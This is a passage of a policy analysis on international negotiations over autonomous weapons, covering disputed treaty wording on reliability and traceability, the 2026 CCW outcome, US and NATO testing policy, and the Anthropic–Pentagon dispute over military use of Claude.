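States argued over the paragraph at the group's final session, which began on 31 August. According to the United Nations' automatic, unofficial transcript, Mexico welcomed the terms as a foundation for human control and accountability, and Peru called them key to compliance with IHL. Australia and Singapore wanted to qualify them with a word such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia said a weapon has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform the people who decide on its use.

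The United Kingdom also wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable", and proposed replacing "traceable" with "explainable". It reasoned that traceability means reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an output, and so is closely related to explainability. Merging the two would lose a distinction, however, because a log can be complete even if nobody can explain the output.

On 3 September the chair circulated a revision that did the reverse, keeping "traceable" and removing "explainable". The chair acknowledged when introducing it that some delegations did not see these words as agreed terms in IHL, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning. The revised opening of the paragraph no longer required states to ensure that people understand the weapon, only that its capabilities and limitations can be understood, because understanding itself is "difficult to ensure".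 This is a significant change, because a manual that warns about irrigation pipes makes the weakness possible to understand even if the commander never opens it.

States still disagreed about the revised text in the afternoon debate, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States said it would prefer to delete the whole provision on reliability, predictability and traceability, though it was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion, saying it was unclear what standards the terms set, especially "traceable". Turkey accepted "adequately reliable" but wanted a similar qualifier for "predictable", because nobody can absolutely guarantee how a learning system will behave.

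Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, and that accountability was hard to imagine without traceability. Switzerland asked how an attacker could assess collateral damage without being able to predict the weapon's effects. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the provision, and several of them regretted that the word "explainable" had been removed.

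Turkey's point is correct, but a qualifier doesn't specify how much reliability is adequate. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions, including reliability as the "probability of correct function". With that definition, states would at least know what to measure, but they would still have to choose a figure or a method for choosing one. No delegation in these debates proposed either.

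### Bias, modifications and manufacture

States disagreed about how firm the duty on bias should be. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should". The revision of 3 September kept "should" and replaced "as much as possible" with "as feasible". The United Kingdom and Switzerland feared that this change would weaken the commitment. Norway considered "feasible" unnecessary because "should" already made the paragraph an encouragement. The United States wanted no qualifier, and the chair provisionally agreed to drop "feasible".

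The United States also asked the group to tie the paragraphs on understanding, bias and automation bias more closely to compliance with IHL. Pakistan and Ireland were open to this, but Switzerland said the measures might also be useful for other purposes. The Patriot shootdowns support the Swiss view. Mistakenly firing on allied aircraft is a grave failure of reliability and supervision, but the rules that protect civilians do not cover it, so a state that tested only for compliance with those rules could miss such a fault.

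Reviews of modified weapons met stronger resistance. The chair had adopted the British term "material" for the changes that would trigger a review, but the United States said it could not accept the provision and Russia wanted to delete it. Brazil called the provision absolutely central and recalled an earlier American alternative that referred to changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. That wording could work well for recognition models if reviewers applied it to error rates, since an update that triples false alarms on farm lorries changes where a commander can lawfully send a drone.

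The chair deleted one paragraph of the December draft, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, with an exception for training and countermeasures. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. Germany, Austria, Ireland and others regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it. Without that paragraph, the draft prohibits only use, so a company could sell a drone that had failed every test outside the desert, and no prohibition in the draft would apply until the buyer launched it.

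### The report of 4 September

On the last evening, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and delegates returned to the room. This is probably why Arab News dated the agreement of 128 countries to Saturday 5 September, although the official date is 4 September.

The chair presented the adopted report the following week, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The chair said that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The adopted report therefore kept the softer wording of 3 September. The chair's summary did not name reliability, predictability, traceability or bias, so it does not show whether those words were changed on the final night.

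The report recommends that states endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which allows them to reopen any paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that the elements create no new obligations, and that every "must" applies to a state only as far as its existing obligations do. It added that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

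Austria said the result fell well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), said the report does not fully reflect the progress made but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

### The November mandate

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the review conference of November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

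Under the consensus rule, those numbers were not enough to secure a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked it. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

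The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia held that existing international humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. It had told the preparatory meeting in September that such weapons could significantly reduce harm and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding protocol.

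Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both judgements are defensible, because the group can now draft an instrument instead of listing elements for one, but the states that objected to "traceable" in September can object again in 2027. Leaving the legal form open may also affect the wording, because a government that would accept "predictable" in a voluntary framework has reason to resist it while the text might still become law.

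### American policy and the capacity to test

American policy on autonomous weapons is more detailed than the UN drafts. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

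The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Testers must repeat earlier tests after a software change to make sure that safety features still work. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which include using "traceable" methods and data and taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. It sets no maximum error rate, so the officials who approve a weapon have to judge how many mistakes are acceptable.

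Such requirements depend on people who can carry out the tests and question the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant and that the cut would save money. The number of tests need not fall, because the armed services run most of them. But DOT&E, which published the failures of the Small Diameter Bomb II, is independent of the programmes it assesses, and with fewer staff it can examine fewer test plans closely.

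Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy prioritized speed. It set a target of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The target applies to general-purpose models, not the software inside a drone, but it shows how little evidence testers can gather in a month. Completing 2,995 independent trials without a failure in 30 days would mean running about 100 a day. The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires by law, but Directive 3000.09 is a policy and does not have that protection.

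The strategy assumes that delay is the greater danger. That assumption is much harder to defend for software that selects targets, because an error may become known only after the attack, if at all. It may be right for software that summarises documents, where a user can notice and correct a mistake.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in February 2026 was partly about who decides when a model is reliable enough. The US military was using Anthropic's language model Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for that purpose and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not reject such weapons in principle, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

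The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

Neither side supported its position with published error rates for Claude in a weapon. Anthropic's caution fits the shortage of public evidence about language models in military use, but a supplier sees little of the conditions in which an armed force would use its model. The Pentagon had a reasonable point about authority, since a government, unlike a company, answers to voters and courts for its wars, but that does not show that the model would work. A contract could have left the decision to the government and made it conditional on test results that both sides had seen.

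### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO members, including the United States and Turkey, had already accepted most of the disputed words. The alliance's 2021 AI strategy lists reliability, "explainability and traceability", and bias mitigation among its principles for responsible use. AI applications are to have well-defined uses, and members are to test them within those uses throughout their service life. The American ethical principles have included "traceable" since 2020.

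These states therefore probably objected at the UN less to the ideas themselves than to making them elements of a possible treaty. A NATO principle guides allies who trust one another and can interpret it for themselves, whereas a rival could one day cite a treaty element to accuse these states of a violation.

The British Ministry of Defence has turned similar principles into internal rules. JSP 936, a November 2024 directive, covers AI across defence and makes named senior officers responsible for applying it. Unlike a list of principles, this gives an engineer who finds a fault someone to report it to, but the ministry still checks its own compliance.

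### Comparing the proposals

States and campaigners have proposed four main approaches, which can be combined.

| Approach | Problem it mainly addresses | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Unreliability in new conditions | Little, without test results and a record of where the weapon went |
| Ban weapons that target people | Errors and bias in judging people | The engagement rule, if they can inspect it |
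| Require testing and limits on use | Unreliability and bias, and explainability if tests examine which cues a model uses | Test records, logs, and breaches of area or time limits |
| Rely on existing law | Any failing, if it leads to an unlawful attack | Mostly what investigators find after harm |

A ban on unforeseeable effects addresses cases such as a drone that has flown only over dry desert being sent to a snowy town, but a state can always claim that it anticipated the effects. Requiring a written prediction before the weapon's first use in a new place would make that claim testable. Suppose a force predicts that its drone will wrongly match no more than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles, and analysts later check 100 independent encounters with such vehicles. If the true rate is 1 in 100, three or more false matches would still occur about 8% of the time, so three would be weak evidence that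 the prediction was wrong. Five or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so if analysts find that many, the force should withdraw the drone from that area.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. This would avoid the difficulty of recognising whether someone is surrendering, wounded or a member of an armed group. The ICRC also fears that such weapons would spread to criminals, armed groups and the police, who under human rights law may use force only as a last resort. But a ban on targeting people would not protect farmers whose pickups resemble weapon carriers, because a drone that attacks vehicles also kills the people inside them.

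To enforce a ban on targeting people, inspectors would have to read the drone's engagement rule, which is simpler software than a trained network and easier to understand. Finding a "person" label in the recognition model would not show a violation, because a drone may need the same label to avoid people. An update could change the rule within minutes, so one inspection before a sale would not be enough.

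Requirements for testing and limits could cover all three problems. Testers can report errors by condition and by group, and can hide parts of images to see which cues a model relies on. Outside inspectors could check such tests without seeing the source code. They could feed 299 new images of civilian vehicles to a sealed copy of the recognition model and record its labels. If the model flagged none, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 1 in 100 for scenes like those. A digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes whenever the software does, would let them confirm later that the force was still using the version they had tested.

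The December draft only encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily and does not include such inspections. Many states would resist them, since an inspector who learned which vehicles a model misses would also learn how to evade the weapon. States might accept inspections by allies more readily than by rivals. Inspections by allies would improve the weapons without giving opponents much reassurance.

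Existing law has the advantage of already applying, including to states that would never join a new treaty. A careful government could write its own test standards now. But outsiders usually learn whether it did so only after something has gone wrong, and then only if the attacker investigates and publishes the result. Months after the Minab school strike, for instance, the United States had still not released its investigation.
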